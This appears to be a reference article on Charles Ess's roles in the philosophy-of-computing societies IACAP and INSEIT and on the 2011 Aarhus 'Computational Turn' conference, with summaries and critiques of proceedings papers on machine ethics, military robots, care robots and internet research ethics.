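# Charles Ess in IACAP and INSEIT, and the 2011 "Computational Turn" Conference and Proceedings

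## What are IACAP and INSEIT, and what positions did Charles Ess hold in them?

The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) are learned societies for the philosophical study of computing. IACAP grew out of conferences that began in 1986 and covers topics from logic software to theories of consciousness. INSEIT dates from 2001 and deals only with ethics. Charles Ess, a philosopher and media scholar, was a founding member of IACAP and organised its first unified international conference, at Aarhus University in Denmark in July 2011. He was president of INSEIT from 2012 to 2015.

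Ess studied philosophy and German at Texas Christian University and took his master's degree and doctorate in philosophy at Pennsylvania State University, with further doctoral research in Zürich, according to IGI Global's author profile, *Charles Ess*. In the United States, he worked at Drury University in Springfield, Missouri, where he became Distinguished Research Professor in Interdisciplinary Studies. He was a visiting professor at Aarhus University in 2007 and professor of information and media studies there from 2009 to 2012, according to the university's *Honorary members*. He then moved to the University of Oslo's Department of Media and Communication, where he is now professor emeritus. From 2007 to 2009, he was president of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a society for internet research in all disciplines. The University of Zurich's *Charles Ess, Prof. em. Dr*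 lists his main subjects as research ethics, digital religion, and virtue ethics in media and communication, with a particular interest in social robots.

### How IACAP grew

Philosophers first met regularly about computers because they wanted to teach with them. IACAP's *History* gives much of the credit to Patrick Suppes, whose logic program VALID showed in the 1970s what a computer could do for a philosophy course. Personal computers then made such software practical for ordinary departments. Philosophy teachers held sessions on it at a workshop at the University of Toledo in 1984, and a panel compared logic programs at a regional meeting of the American Philosophical Association in spring 1985. Discussions after that panel led to a separate "Workshop for Developers of CAI in Philosophy" (CAI stood for computer-assisted instruction) at Cleveland State University on 22 and 23 March 1986.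 Its sessions covered only the practical details of building the software.

The workshop became a yearly Computing and Philosophy (CAP) conference, which was held at Michigan State, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford over the next four years. Its subject widened as philosophers who had started by writing teaching software began to use computers in research and to ask what computation is. They came to call this double change the "computational turn". By 1990 Robert Cavalier was running the series, though without a formal title. From 1993 it was based at his own university, Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, under a steering committee. According to IACAP's list of past conferences, every annual meeting from then until 2000 was at Carnegie Mellon except the 1998 one, which took place at the World Congress of Philosophy.

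The conferences expanded quickly after that. Oregon State University held a west-coast meeting in January 2001. Glasgow opened the European series, E-CAP, and the Australian National University opened an Asia-Pacific one in November 2003. Meanwhile, the steering committee worked to set up a formal association, and IACAP ratified its constitution in 2004. At least two of the regional conferences were already running by then, so the association brought together conferences it had not created.

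Five CAP events took place under IACAP in 2009, two in Mexico City and the others in Indiana, Barcelona and Tokyo. After the 2010 North American meeting, as the presidency passed from the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi to Anthony Beavers, the association decided to merge the regional series into one yearly conference, first held in Aarhus in 2011. The conference has continued, and IACAP scheduled the 2026 meeting for July at the University of Kansas.

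IACAP's purpose, under the current revision of its *Constitution* (2022), is to promote interaction among philosophers, computer scientists and scholars in related fields. Anyone who pays the annual dues is a member, and members elect the officers for three-year terms.

### How INSEIT grew, and how it differs

INSEIT came out of a conference series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), and a journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven founded both. He planned the journal with the publisher Kluwer at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1998 and launched it in 1999. According to INSEIT's *History*, van den Hoven, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and a few others proposed a society at the CEPE meeting in London in December 1998. They set the next CEPE, at Dartmouth in July 2000, as the deadline for a charter. Everyone present at Dartmouth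 could vote on the resolution, which passed, and a committee ran elections that autumn. The society formally began on 1 January 2001 with Johnson as its first president.

CEPE remained INSEIT's main conference. According to the society's summer 2008 newsletter, it was held about every two years, alternating between Europe and the United States, and the eighth was due in Corfu in 2009. The Philosophy Documentation Center, which handles INSEIT's memberships, states in *International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT)* that the society co-sponsors the series.

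The two societies differ most in scope. INSEIT describes itself as "distinctly devoted to normative issues", meaning questions about how people should design, use and distribute information technology, and what institutions should develop around it. IACAP lists information and computer ethics as one of fourteen conference topics, alongside artificial intelligence, artificial life, logic, metaphysics, electronic publishing and virtual reality. "Computational Monadology", which Eric Steinhart presented at the 1995 CAP conference, would not have fit naturally at CEPE, but the privacy and surveillance papers that CEPE invited for 2009 could have gone to either conference.

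The two societies were much less separate in membership, and several of Ess's colleagues were active in both. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, was a founding member of IACAP and later president of INSEIT. Floridi sat on INSEIT's board in 2008 while he was president of IACAP. Philip Brey, of the University of Twente, was IACAP's conference coordinator in 2012 and followed Ess as president of INSEIT in 2016. Someone with Ess's interests could work in both societies without changing field.

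### Ess's positions in order

| Date | Position | Society or conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Contributor to a session on computer-mediated communication | CAP conference, Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2004 | Founding member | IACAP |
| 2006 | Co-chair, with May Thorseth | E-CAP, Trondheim |
| 2011 | Organiser | First unified IACAP conference, Aarhus |
| 2012–2015 | President | INSEIT |

Ess was at the CAP conferences nearly a decade before IACAP had a constitution. The programme in IACAP's *CAP 1995 at Carnegie Mellon University* lists him on the opening day, 11 August 1995, in a session called "Philosophical Perspectives on Computer-Mediated Communication", with Dag Elgesem of Norway's National Committee for Research Ethics and John Lawrence of Morningside College. Computer-mediated communication was not one of the meeting's main subjects. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial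 intelligence, gave that day's keynote on human reasoning and formal logic, and much of the rest of the meeting concerned teaching software and the philosophy of mind. Johnson spoke in a separate session on computer ethics.

The founding members of IACAP include Ron Barnette, Selmer Bringsjord, Terrell Bynum, Cavalier, Preston Covey, Marvin Croy, Ess, Moor, Nelson Pole and Saul Traiger. Eight of these ten, including Ess, were on the 1995 programme. The founders were largely regulars of the old American conference, and Ess belonged to that group before he took part in the European one.

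Dodig-Crnkovic and Stuart (2006) name Ess among the scholars associated with the 2005 E-CAP, held at Mälardalen University in Sweden. They list him with two affiliations, Drury and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. They also list Thorseth, of NTNU, with whom he ran the next E-CAP.

### E-CAP 2006 in Trondheim

The fourth E-CAP, held on NTNU's Dragvoll campus from 22 to 24 June 2006, was the first large conference that Ess ran for the computing-and-philosophy community. He already had experience running conferences, and in the same year he co-chaired CATaC, a separate series on culture, technology and communication. He held a second professorship at NTNU attached to its programmes in globalisation and applied ethics, which both paid for E-CAP. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence cooperated in organising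 it.

*19.462 Computing and Philosophy (4th European meeting)* (Ess, 2005) contains the second call for papers, which Ess sent to Humanist, a long-running e-mail list for computing in the humanities. Extended abstracts of about 1,000 words were due by late January, and final papers could run to 3,500 words. The call listed thirteen research areas as "suggestive, but not exclusive". Ess quoted "Exemplary persons seek harmony, not sameness" from the *Analects* of Confucius under his signature.

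By the spring there was a programme. Ess, in *call for participation*, announced three keynote speakers, one to open each day:

- Raymond Turner, a computer scientist at the University of Essex
- Lucas Introna, of Lancaster University's Centre for the Study of Technology and Organisation
- Vincent Hendricks, of the philosophy department at Roskilde University in Denmark

The thirteen suggested areas had become ten tracks. Computational linguistics, global information infrastructures and new models of logic software no longer had their own tracks. Four tracks dealt with theory. Floridi chaired ontology, Lars-Göran Johansson the philosophy of information, Amnon Eden and Turner the philosophy of computer science, and Chris Dobbyn "Intersections", a track for work between logic, epistemology and computing. Susan Stuart chaired the track on consciousness, and Colin Allen the one on biological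 information and artificial life. Teresa Numerico chaired computer-based teaching, the subject with which the CAP series had started twenty years earlier.

The other three tracks were closer to Ess's own concerns. Brey chaired information and computing ethics, and Alison Adam, of the University of Salford, chaired gender research and feminist studies of technology. Ess and Thorseth chaired the track on the ethical and political dimensions of information technology under globalisation. This track was most plainly the co-chairs' own creation, since it matched both their work and the NTNU programme that was helping to fund the event. Ess used the ethics and gender tracks to draw in outsiders. When he posted the call to AoIR's mailing list, he noted that the conference was not directly about internet research but that members in Europe might be interested in those two tracks, and he pointed out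 that Adam was an AoIR member.

Ess also wrote in the call that E-CAP's culture "discourages paper reading" and that speakers should present their ideas and leave room for lively discussion and informal networking. He attributed the same practice to the sister conferences in North America and the Asia-Pacific region, so it is better evidence of what CAP meetings were like than of what Ess changed in them.

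That August, the North American CAP conference met at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and opened with a panel on computer and information ethics. In a blog post about the meeting, *North-American Computing And Philosophy Conference*, Floridi (2006) shortened the field's name to ICE and credited the "catchy acronym" to Ess. This passing remark by a friendly colleague does not settle who used the acronym first.

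### Offices held and not held

Five years after Trondheim, Ess organised the Aarhus conference. The preface to its proceedings, *The Computational Turn*, lists him as organiser and Ruth Hagengruber of Paderborn University as programme chair (Ess and Hagengruber, 2011). He was never president of IACAP. The association's own list gives Cavalier, as founder, followed by Jon Dorbolo (2003–2006), Floridi (2006–2011), Beavers (2011–2013), Mariarosaria Taddeo (2013–2016), Don Berkich (2016–2022) and Steve McKinlay (2022–2025).

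Ess is also absent from the surviving lists of lesser officers. IACAP (2012) announced a cabinet that took office on 15 January 2012, and he held none of its twelve positions, which ranged from treasurer to newsletter editor. Nor is he on a roster that IACAP (2012) dates to the same day, though it must be later because it lists Taddeo as president. Neither list covers the minor offices of 2004 to 2011, so he may have held one then, but there is no sign that he did. His known service to IACAP was helping to found it and running conferences.

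Ess held executive office in INSEIT. INSEIT's *Executive Board* lists him as the society's fourth president, after Johnson, Moor and Herman Tavani. His term ran from 2012 to 2015 and began as he was leaving Aarhus for Oslo. He was not on the board in the summer of 2008, when the newsletter named Tavani as president and Kenneth Himma, Floridi, Frances Grodzinsky, Brey and Keith Miller as the other members. Tavani had been one of the society's first co-directors before becoming president, and Brey and Miller, the two presidents after Ess, had both served on the 2008 board. Ess may have joined the board between 2009 and 2011. If he did not, he took a less usual route to the presidency than his immediate predecessor and successor.

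## What was the 2011 Aarhus conference for, and how was it organised?

The Aarhus conference of 4 to 6 July 2011 replaced IACAP's regional meetings with a single yearly one and celebrated 25 years of CAP conferences, counting from the Cleveland workshop of 1986. The organisers combined these two purposes under the theme "The Computational Turn: Past, Presents, Futures?"

### From regional conferences to one meeting

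IACAP lists 23 regional CAP conferences between 2003 and 2010: eight in North America, eight in Europe, five in the Asia-Pacific region and two in Latin America. The last was the European meeting in Munich in October 2010. IACAP decided to merge the series during the handover from Floridi to Beavers.

IACAP records when it took this decision, but not why or who proposed it. The motive may have been to reduce travel, since anyone who wanted to follow the whole field in 2009 would have had to go to three continents. There is no sign that Ess proposed the merger. His role was to host the first conference that came out of it.

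The new conference was to alternate between North America and Europe, leaving out the Asia-Pacific region. The region's last meeting was in Tokyo in October 2009, and IACAP has not held a yearly conference in the region since.

The title page of the proceedings reads "First International Conference of IACAP", although the American conferences had been called international as early as 1989 and IACAP had existed since 2004. Aarhus was the first conference to bring the regional series together under the association's own name. Ess did not distinguish strictly between the association and the earlier conferences. In his acknowledgements he wrote of IACAP's "now 25-year history", although the Cleveland workshop took place 18 years before the association had a constitution.

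### The argument of the call

The call for papers, which IACAP circulated on a logic mailing list, opens with a short history. Philosophers in the West have thought about computation since at least Leibniz. Electronic computers began in the 1940s as a few machines that filled several rooms, and by 2011 they were everywhere. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was already writing about their ethical and social effects in 1950. By the 1980s, according to the call, philosophical interest in computation had become broad and influential enough to be called a "computational turn".

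The call describes two streams of work within that turn. Philosophers used the new machines on old questions in logic, ethics, epistemology and elsewhere. Computer scientists and mathematicians found that their own work raised philosophical questions, whether or not they wanted them. The call presents the first CAP conference as a result of both groups' need to talk across disciplines.

Robin Hill, who teaches philosophy at the University of Wyoming, makes a similar distinction in *The Work and Inspiration of the International Association For Computing and Philosophy*. She separates the question of how philosophy can use the computer from the question that attracted her, which is what philosophy can tell us about computer science. Her guest in the piece, Don Berkich, then IACAP's executive director, argues for the first kind of work. He thinks speculation about the mind lacks credence until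 somebody does the hard work of building computational models.

The call's history is weakest on 1986, when the Cleveland workshop dealt only with teaching software. The wider subjects came later, so the two streams describe the later CAP conferences better than they explain why the conferences began.

The phrase "computational turn" is also hard to date. The call says that the activity of the 1980s justified the phrase, which doesn't necessarily mean anyone was using it then. Lokhorst's review of Bynum and Moor's collection, *The Digital Phoenix*, credits it to Leslie Burkholder, who edited *Philosophy and the Computer* in 1992.

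Ess had used the term "computational turn" well before Aarhus. In *Revolution?*, his chapter for a handbook of the digital humanities, he explained that computers had given philosophers "new kinds of laboratories" for testing old hypotheses. His main example was artificial intelligence. He argued that philosophers learned from its failures as well as its successes, because both helped to show how far computation and consciousness overlap. The chapter also includes Leibniz and Wiener, so Ess already knew much of the history in the 2011 call. But the chapter defines the turn by what computers did for philosophers, while the call gave computer scientists an equal part in it. This suited an association that wanted both professions at its conference.

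Ess and Hagengruber reused most of the call in their preface to the proceedings, but changed its "bewildering array" of intersections between computation and philosophy to an "extensive" array.

The theme was optional. IACAP promised to accept papers from across the whole field and encouraged authors to consider the past, present and possible future of their topics. Of the 90 track papers in the table of contents, only four have titles that echo the theme, and all four were in the track for multidisciplinary work.

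### David Berry's "computational turn"

Another group of scholars was using the phrase "computational turn" for something else. David Berry, a theorist of software and digital media, had used it as the title of a one-day workshop on 9 March 2010, with the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and the media theorist Lev Manovich as keynote speakers. Stunlaw's *Workshop* (2010), the notice on his blog, describes a "new 'computational turn'" in which the arts and humanities borrow techniques from computer science to read texts. Sixteen months later, IACAP celebrated the 25th anniversary of what it called the computational turn.

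In *The Computational Turn*, David Berry (2011) applied the term "computational turn" to the arts, humanities and social sciences, where scholars were using technology to change the basis of their concepts and theories. One of his examples is "distant reading", Franco Moretti's name for studying literature in bulk. A canon of 200 nineteenth-century British novels is less than one per cent of those published, and reading the rest at one a day would take about a century. Another example is Tanya Clement's work on Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of almost 900 pages with only about 5,000 different words. Clement used text mining to chart its repetitions and found that the book has two corresponding halves, where earlier critics had seen chaos.

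Berry also thought these tools change what scholars can know. A computer can process only discrete units, so some information is lost when a text or picture is digitised. He wanted humanities scholars to study the code and to question habits they took for granted, such as close reading and the choice of a canon. He suggested that the digital might become the unifying idea of the university, as reason had been for Kant and culture for Humboldt.

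The two uses of "computational turn" overlap only in part. IACAP's covers logic, theories of mind, computer ethics and the philosophical problems of computer science, most of which Berry leaves aside. Berry's covers literary and historical research. IACAP's call listed neither among its invited disciplines, although it did list robotics, engineering and the social sciences. The two uses are closest on the question of what computation is, which Berry assigns to philosophy and which was a standard topic at CAP conferences.

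Both sides kept using the phrase. IACAP still describes its subject as "the computational and informational turn". In media studies, van Es and Schäfer use the phrase in Berry's sense in *Introduction*, where they cite him and propose "the computational turn" as a better name for what people call "big data".

### Committee, tracks and submissions

Ess was organising chair from the start. The call lists Hagengruber as an ordinary member of the programme committee, but by the conference she was programme chair. Twelve of the committee's 15 members worked in Europe, and Beavers was the only one from the United States. Soraj Hongladarom came from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and Carson Reynolds from the University of Tokyo, and both universities had hosted the Asia-Pacific series. Others worked in places where E-CAP had met, including Mälardalen, Twente, Montpellier and Barcelona. The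 regional conferences had ended, but people from the institutions that had hosted them helped choose the first joint programme.

Authors sent an extended abstract of about 1,000 words directly to the chairs of their chosen track, with a shorter version for the website and booklet. The original deadline was 15 February 2011. IACAP's *Call* for the social computing track gave 28 February, and its *Call* for the robotics track later gave the week of 14 March.

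| Track | Chairs named in the call | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of computer science | Raymond Turner, Rainhard Bengez | 16 |
| Philosophy of information and cognition | Orlin Vakarelov | 10 |
| Autonomous robots and artificial cognitive systems | Matthias Scheutz, Mark Bishop | 11 |
| Technosecurity, from everyday surveillance to digital warfare | Jutta Weber, Doris Allhutter | 6 |
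| Information ethics and robot ethics | John Sullins, Mark Coeckelbergh | 8 |
| Multidisciplinary perspectives | Jan van Leeuwen | 12 |
| Social computing | Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Judith Simon | 11 |
| IT, culture and globalisation | Soraj Hongladarom, Philip Brey | 4 |
| Surveillance and sousveillance | Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Anders Albrechtslund | 5 |
| Machines and mentality (special interest group) | Marcello Guarini, Paul Bello | 7 |

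The 2006 conference in Trondheim also had ten tracks, but the subjects had changed by 2011. Two tracks in Aarhus dealt with surveillance and security, and robots had become prominent. Gender research and computer-based teaching no longer had tracks, although the conference was celebrating the anniversary of a workshop on computer-based teaching. The globalisation track, which Ess had chaired in Trondheim, drew the fewest papers.

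The social computing track applied the call's two-way argument to one subject. Its description covered blogs, wikis and social networks, where computers connect people, and computer models researchers build to explain how people behave.

### Keynotes, awards and money

The programme also had five keynote speakers, four of whom spoke because they held an office or had won a prize. Beavers gave the presidential address. Terrell Bynum, a founding member of IACAP, received the Covey Award for lifetime achievement, which had previously gone to Ed Zalta and John Searle. John Sullins of Sonoma State University received the Herbert A. Simon Award for outstanding research by early-career scholars. IACAP's *Call for Nominations* lists him as its second winner, after Mariarosaria Taddeo in 2010. Cameron Buckner received the Brian Michael Goldberg Award, which Carnegie Mellon sponsored, for graduate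 research.

The fifth speaker, Katja Franko Aas, was a criminologist at the University of Oslo who studied biometric identification and border control. The early call had listed one of the five keynotes as "to be announced", and it was the only one open to an outsider. Aas's subject fitted the two tracks on surveillance.

For the first time in the conference series, IACAP offered travel bursaries to younger scholars. Up to six bursaries of $500 each were available to the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who submitted the best work. Johnny Søraker, a philosopher at Twente, chaired the committee that awarded them. Each bursary would have covered only part of a journey from another continent.

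Most of the other support that Ess acknowledged was local. He wrote that without help and money from his own department, Information and Media Studies, the conference "would simply not have taken place at Aarhus University". The university provided rooms and a member of staff who advised on the budget and registration. The Heinz Nixdorf Institute at Hagengruber's university, Paderborn, helped pay for printing the proceedings.

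Ten of the eleven members of the IACAP cabinet that took office in January 2012 had been on the Aarhus programme or its committee. Sullins became treasurer, Søraker technical manager and Guarini executive director.

### The yearly conference since 2011

IACAP has kept the single-conference format. It lists 15 meetings from 2011 to 2026, with none in 2020. Eight were in Europe and seven in North America, including one in Mexico City. The planned alternation between the two continents began a year late, because the 2012 meeting in Birmingham was also in Europe, but it has held since.

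IACAP has often held its conference jointly with other organisations. The Birmingham meeting was a world congress in honour of Alan Turing, held with the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB). IACAP met with INSEIT's CEPE conference in 2015 and again in 2021 in Hamburg, where Judith Simon, one of the Aarhus track chairs, was the host. IACAP and AISB met jointly again at the University of Twente from 1 to 3 July 2025. Brey gave the AISB keynote, and the winners of the Covey and Simon awards gave the other two keynotes.

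IACAP still uses parts of the 2011 format. Its *CfP* for the 2026 conference at the University of Kansas again set out three days in July (15 to 17), a list of tracks and extended abstracts of up to 1,000 words. The award lectures also continue. IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner* announced a keynote on the work of Tom Sterkenburg, who studies the theory of machine learning.

Authors now submit through a central website instead of writing to the track chairs, and the meetings now include symposia and workshops as well as individual talks. The 2014 programme, on the website of PT-AI (a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI), already had a symposium and a session for young researchers running in parallel with ordinary papers. The 2021 call offered younger scholars mentoring and a prize for the best student paper, but no travel bursaries.

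The Kansas call had 16 regular tracks and three special ones, on automation in science, the epistemology of machine learning, and how philosophers should use large language models in their own work. One of the regular tracks was computer-mediated communication, the subject of Ess's 1995 session.

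## What is in the proceedings, and what became of the work?

IACAP (2011) published the Aarhus proceedings as a book of abstracts through the Münster publisher Monsenstein und Vannerdat. It contains 96 contributions: five keynotes, a panel and the 90 track papers. Including references, the track papers are one to six pages long and average a little over three.

The authors wrote these texts before the conference, and many describe a longer paper still to come. Johnny Søraker, for instance, distinguishes technology's effects on the world from its effects on the mind, but leaves the justification to "the full paper". Quite a few of the other arguments also stop just before the difficult part. The book is good evidence of which problems people wanted to discuss in 2011 and which positions they started from, but poor evidence of what they said in Aarhus, and it includes none of the discussion.

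### Editors and page numbers

The title page and imprint list no editor. Leuphana University's catalogue record for Sebastian Vehlken's *Operational Images* (2011), an abstract on computer simulation, lists Ess and Hagengruber as editors. In his acknowledgements, Ess credits only Hagengruber with "editing, and producing these Proceedings". She probably did the editorial work, and cataloguers may have added Ess because he signed the preface with her.

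The same record puts Vehlken's abstract on pages 320 to 323, but in the online copy it starts on page 275, too large a difference for a typing error. The online copy of Ess and Hagengruber's volume has 336 pages, about 60 of them after the start of Vehlken's abstract. If the abstract started on page 320 and the same material followed, the volume would run to about 380 pages. Either the cataloguer worked from a draft or a second typesetting exists, so a page citation is clear only if it identifies the copy used.

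The editing was light. Shannon Vallor's section numbers jump from 2 to 5, and much of Leon Hempel's text appears twice. The table of contents lists two papers by "Steve McKinley", presumably the Steve McKinlay who became IACAP's president in 2022.

### Beavers on whether ethics is computable

Beavers devoted his presidential address to how well-behaved machines might change the meaning of the word "moral". He started from a claim by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson that ethics "must be made computable" to show exactly how agents ought to behave, and asked what would be lost if it were.

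Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, a chapter then awaiting publication, Beavers described how the word "thinking" had since lost its connection to thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He could call his phone smart, for example, without meaning that it was wise. He feared that "moral" would change in meaning in the same way.

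The argument begins with a principle usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beavers added that "ought" also implies "might not", because a duty makes sense only for an agent who could fail to fulfill it, and only such an agent deserves praise or blame. A machine with real Kantian duties would therefore have to be capable of wrongdoing, and Beavers concluded that building one would be wrong.

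He then argued that a person or machine that can act morally must have parts that make this possible, whether in software or in "wetware". He concluded that a moral theory is viable only if it can be implemented in real working agents.

Together, these claims cause trouble for anyone who wants to build a safe machine, one that behaves well and cannot behave badly. Such a machine fails the "might not" condition, so it has no duties in Kant's sense, and people can call it moral only by changing what the word requires. Ethics would then be a matter of outward behaviour and would no longer require conscience, felt responsibility or accountability. Beavers called this the threat of moral nihilism. In his abstract, he leaves open whether this change would be a disaster or a redefinition of ethics that was "long overdue and needed".

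The "might not" condition is the easiest part to attack. Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, “Ought” Implies “Can” and Moral Obligation*, rejects the principle that "ought" implies "able not to", though she is writing about determinism, not robots. She could not bring herself to saw the arms off a healthy child for any sum of money, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no duty to refrain. She thinks it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but at worst pointless to demand what someone cannot avoid doing.

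If Elzein is right, a machine that cannot do harm could still have a duty not to, provided it can have duties at all. But she also thinks she deserves no praise for leaving children's arms alone, so her objection counts against Beavers's claim about duty but not his claim about praise and blame. Beavers also gets some support from Kant, who held that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly holy will, which could not go wrong.

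Beavers's requirement that a theory be implementable is modest if human beings count as working agents, since any theory that people can live by then passes. If Beavers meant that an engineer must be able to build the theory into a machine, the requirement is doubtful, because it does not follow from "ought implies can", which concerns what the agent with the duty can do. Researchers are still trying to build such machines. Stenseke's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *How to build nice robots* (2025), proposes a design for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics and describes problems with using normative theories to design moral machines.

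It is also possible to call a machine moral without changing the word for people. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, defines several ways in which machines could be moral, and Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* lists his categories:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose effects people can judge ethically.
- Implicit ethical agents have designs that avoid bad effects.
- Explicit ethical agents can reason about ethics.
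- Full ethical agents are the highest category, and ordinary adults belong to it.

With these categories, an engineer can say that a machine reasons about ethics without claiming anything about its conscience. Beavers could answer that people drop such qualifications in ordinary speech, as they did with "smart". Because his worry is partly a prediction about how people will talk, a better classification doesn't refute it.

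White's *Autonomous Reboot* takes up Beavers's problem but reaches a different conclusion. White agrees that a real Kantian machine would have to be free to act immorally, but he argues that morality requires people to create such machines, and that the right kind would have to receive human rights. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Anthony Beavers*, Beavers later used a fellowship there to work on a different approach, a "Machine Command Theory of Ethics", which is partly analogous to the theory that right and wrong depend on God's commands.

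### Other routes to a moral machine

Two of Beavers's colleagues at Aarhus were more hopeful. Sullins used his award lecture to answer the objection that robots can never have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. He proposed a system modelled on IBM's Watson, the question-answering computer, which would search documents for cases similar to the one the robot faced. The robot could then make more nuanced decisions without practical wisdom of its own. Beavers was worried about something very close to this, that machines would behave well with nothing behind their conduct.

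Hagengruber also started from Kant but drew nearly the opposite lesson. John Searle had argued that robots could not have institutions such as promising, because a promise depends on human language and on people accepting an obligation. Hagengruber replied that a promise is valid because the idea of keeping it involves no contradiction, whether or not anyone understands this. She argued that a computer can link the two halves of an exchange across time, so engineers could build at least some social institutions. Her reply explains how a machine could carry out a promise, but it does less to explain why breaking one would be wrong, the part Searle thought machines lacked.

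Daniel Hromada asked how to build a machine that can adapt to anything but cannot rewrite its own moral rules. His design has four layers. The first two, built into the hardware, are a set of fixed prohibitions modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a version of Kant's categorical imperative that tests imagined worlds for contradictions. The machine would learn the other two, which are a code of local laws and customs and a store of moral lessons from myths and history. Hromada saw that the Kantian test might never finish running, which would be dangerous in a vehicle that had just entered a pedestrian zone, so he used the fixed prohibitions to stop the test.

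Mark Waser thought much of this effort was unnecessary. He was replying to Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who had argued at the Munich E-CAP the year before that a machine far more intelligent than people would not necessarily be benevolent. Waser agreed that intelligence, which he defined as the ability to achieve goals, was not enough, because it would only make a machine with an evil goal better at achieving it. He distinguished this from wisdom, which he defined as choosing to fulfil as many goals as possible.

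Waser relied on game theory. Players in a repeated game have a reason to cheat near the finish if they know when it will end, but in an open-ended game they do better by keeping potential partners. Others also need fewer resources to defend themselves against an agent with a record of honesty, and they can share some of what they save with that agent. Waser concluded that sufficiently far-sighted machines will develop benevolence as a drive unless something counteracts it.

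This is weaker than his title, "Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence". Waser granted that the drive operates only where it does not conflict directly with a machine's goals, and Fox and Shulman feared exactly that kind of conflict. Cooperation also benefits a machine only when the other side has something to offer or can retaliate. Waser suggested that more powerful benevolent beings would punish a machine that destroyed useful beings, but he gave no reason to think the more powerful ones would exist.

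### Robots that kill and robots that care

The sharpest disagreement in IACAP's volume concerns weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to give robots moral emotions. He and Patrick Ulam had built an "ethical adaptor", software for lethal military robots that uses a mathematical model of guilt. When an attack does more damage than expected, the program changes the robot's later behaviour to make this less likely to happen again. They had tested it in simulation. Arkin also hoped to give compassion and remorse to robots that look after children and old people.

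Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argued that people have a right not to be killed by a machine, even in war. Soldiers may lose their right not to be killed, but that does not mean an enemy may kill them by any means. Killing is justified only if a moral agent considers the person's rights before deciding, and an automated decision involves no such deliberation.

Asaro supported this with the "castle laws" of many American states, which let householders use force against intruders. These laws do not generally let householders set booby traps, and he regarded a home-defence robot as a sophisticated booby trap. He then extended the comparison to the battlefield.

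Arkin's and Asaro's positions conflict, though neither man's abstract mentions the other's work. Arkin took the arrival of lethal robots as given and tried to reduce the harm they do. Asaro's objection would apply even to a robot that never hit the wrong person. He also demanded deliberation before each death, whereas Arkin's guilt model works after the event.

Asaro's argument depends on a technical definition of "killing by machine", which he mentioned but did not give. Without it, a reader cannot tell why the argument rules out an autonomous drone but not, say, a missile that a soldier fires at a distant target. He also allowed that an artificial agent with real moral autonomy could be justified in killing, so the right he defended is a right not to be killed by a machine that cannot deliberate.

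Ryan Tonkens, of York University in Toronto, opposed automated warfare on other grounds. Just war theory requires that somebody be held responsible for what happens, and punishing a robot is futile if it cannot suffer. Keeping a human in charge solves that problem, but then people still die in battle and make the mistakes that robots were meant to prevent. Tonkens accepted that machines might sometimes behave better than soldiers, but he still preferred to keep them simple and under human control.

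Paul Bello, Selmer Bringsjord and Marcello Guarini doubted that such control would last. American policy at the time required a human in the decision loop, and they expected pressure on that policy to grow as robots became more reliable and, above all, cheaper. They proposed a "decathlon" of tests for whether a robot could count as a moral agent and take the blame.

Vallor, then at Santa Clara University, wrote about robots that look after the old, the sick and the disabled. Other philosophers had asked how these machines would affect the people receiving care, but Vallor asked how they would affect the people who give it. She argued that caring for someone can teach patience and empathy, since people acquire virtues by practice, as Aristotle thought. She also drew on Nel Noddings's ethics of care, in which the caring relationship is the source of a person's moral ideal, and on Martha Nussbaum's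 theory of human capabilities, in which looking after others helps to develop emotion, practical reason and ties to other people.

Vallor did not oppose the robots, and thought using them might even be a duty where no acceptable alternative existed. She took seriously Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that machines could do the draining chores and leave people more energy for the rest of the care. It is unclear which chores those are, since washing a parent may be drudgery to one carer and an important part of the relationship to another. Vallor called for a study of which practices matter most. Her argument also gives little guidance when a carer's moral growth conflicts with a patient's comfort.

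### Research ethics and identity online

Ess contributed to the front matter and to a panel on internet research ethics, but he has no track paper in the book. His fellow panelists were Elizabeth Buchanan and Jeremy Mauger, both from the University of Wisconsin system. The book lists Buchanan as co-director of INSEIT, so Ess was already working with one of its officers the year before he became president.

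The three described a young field whose problems did not fit older research rules well. Online surveys raise new privacy questions, and it is unclear how anonymous people in a chat room are. A scholar who copies material from a public blog is quoting a published text, but is also studying a person who never agreed to take part. Ess and his colleagues proposed to begin with real cases of this kind and then present two projects. One was a revision of the ethical guidelines that AoIR had adopted in 2002, before social media spread. The other was an online library and research centre with a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

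The panel asked the audience for help rather than defending a thesis, and its requests included a "conceptual map" of how research ethics related to the rest of computing and philosophy. AoIR went on to revise the guidelines, issuing a second version in 2012, with Annette Markham and Buchanan as lead authors, and a third in 2020, with Ess among the authors.

Pak-Hang Wong, of the University of Twente, dealt with a related problem. Noëmi Manders-Huits had argued that designers of identity systems should let individuals shape how they appear, as well as protecting them from theft and snooping. Wong agreed, but thought she had overlooked the part other people play in shaping how someone appears. A Facebook profile includes a person's friends and conversations as well as what that person typed, so Wong argued that giving the individual more control will never be enough.

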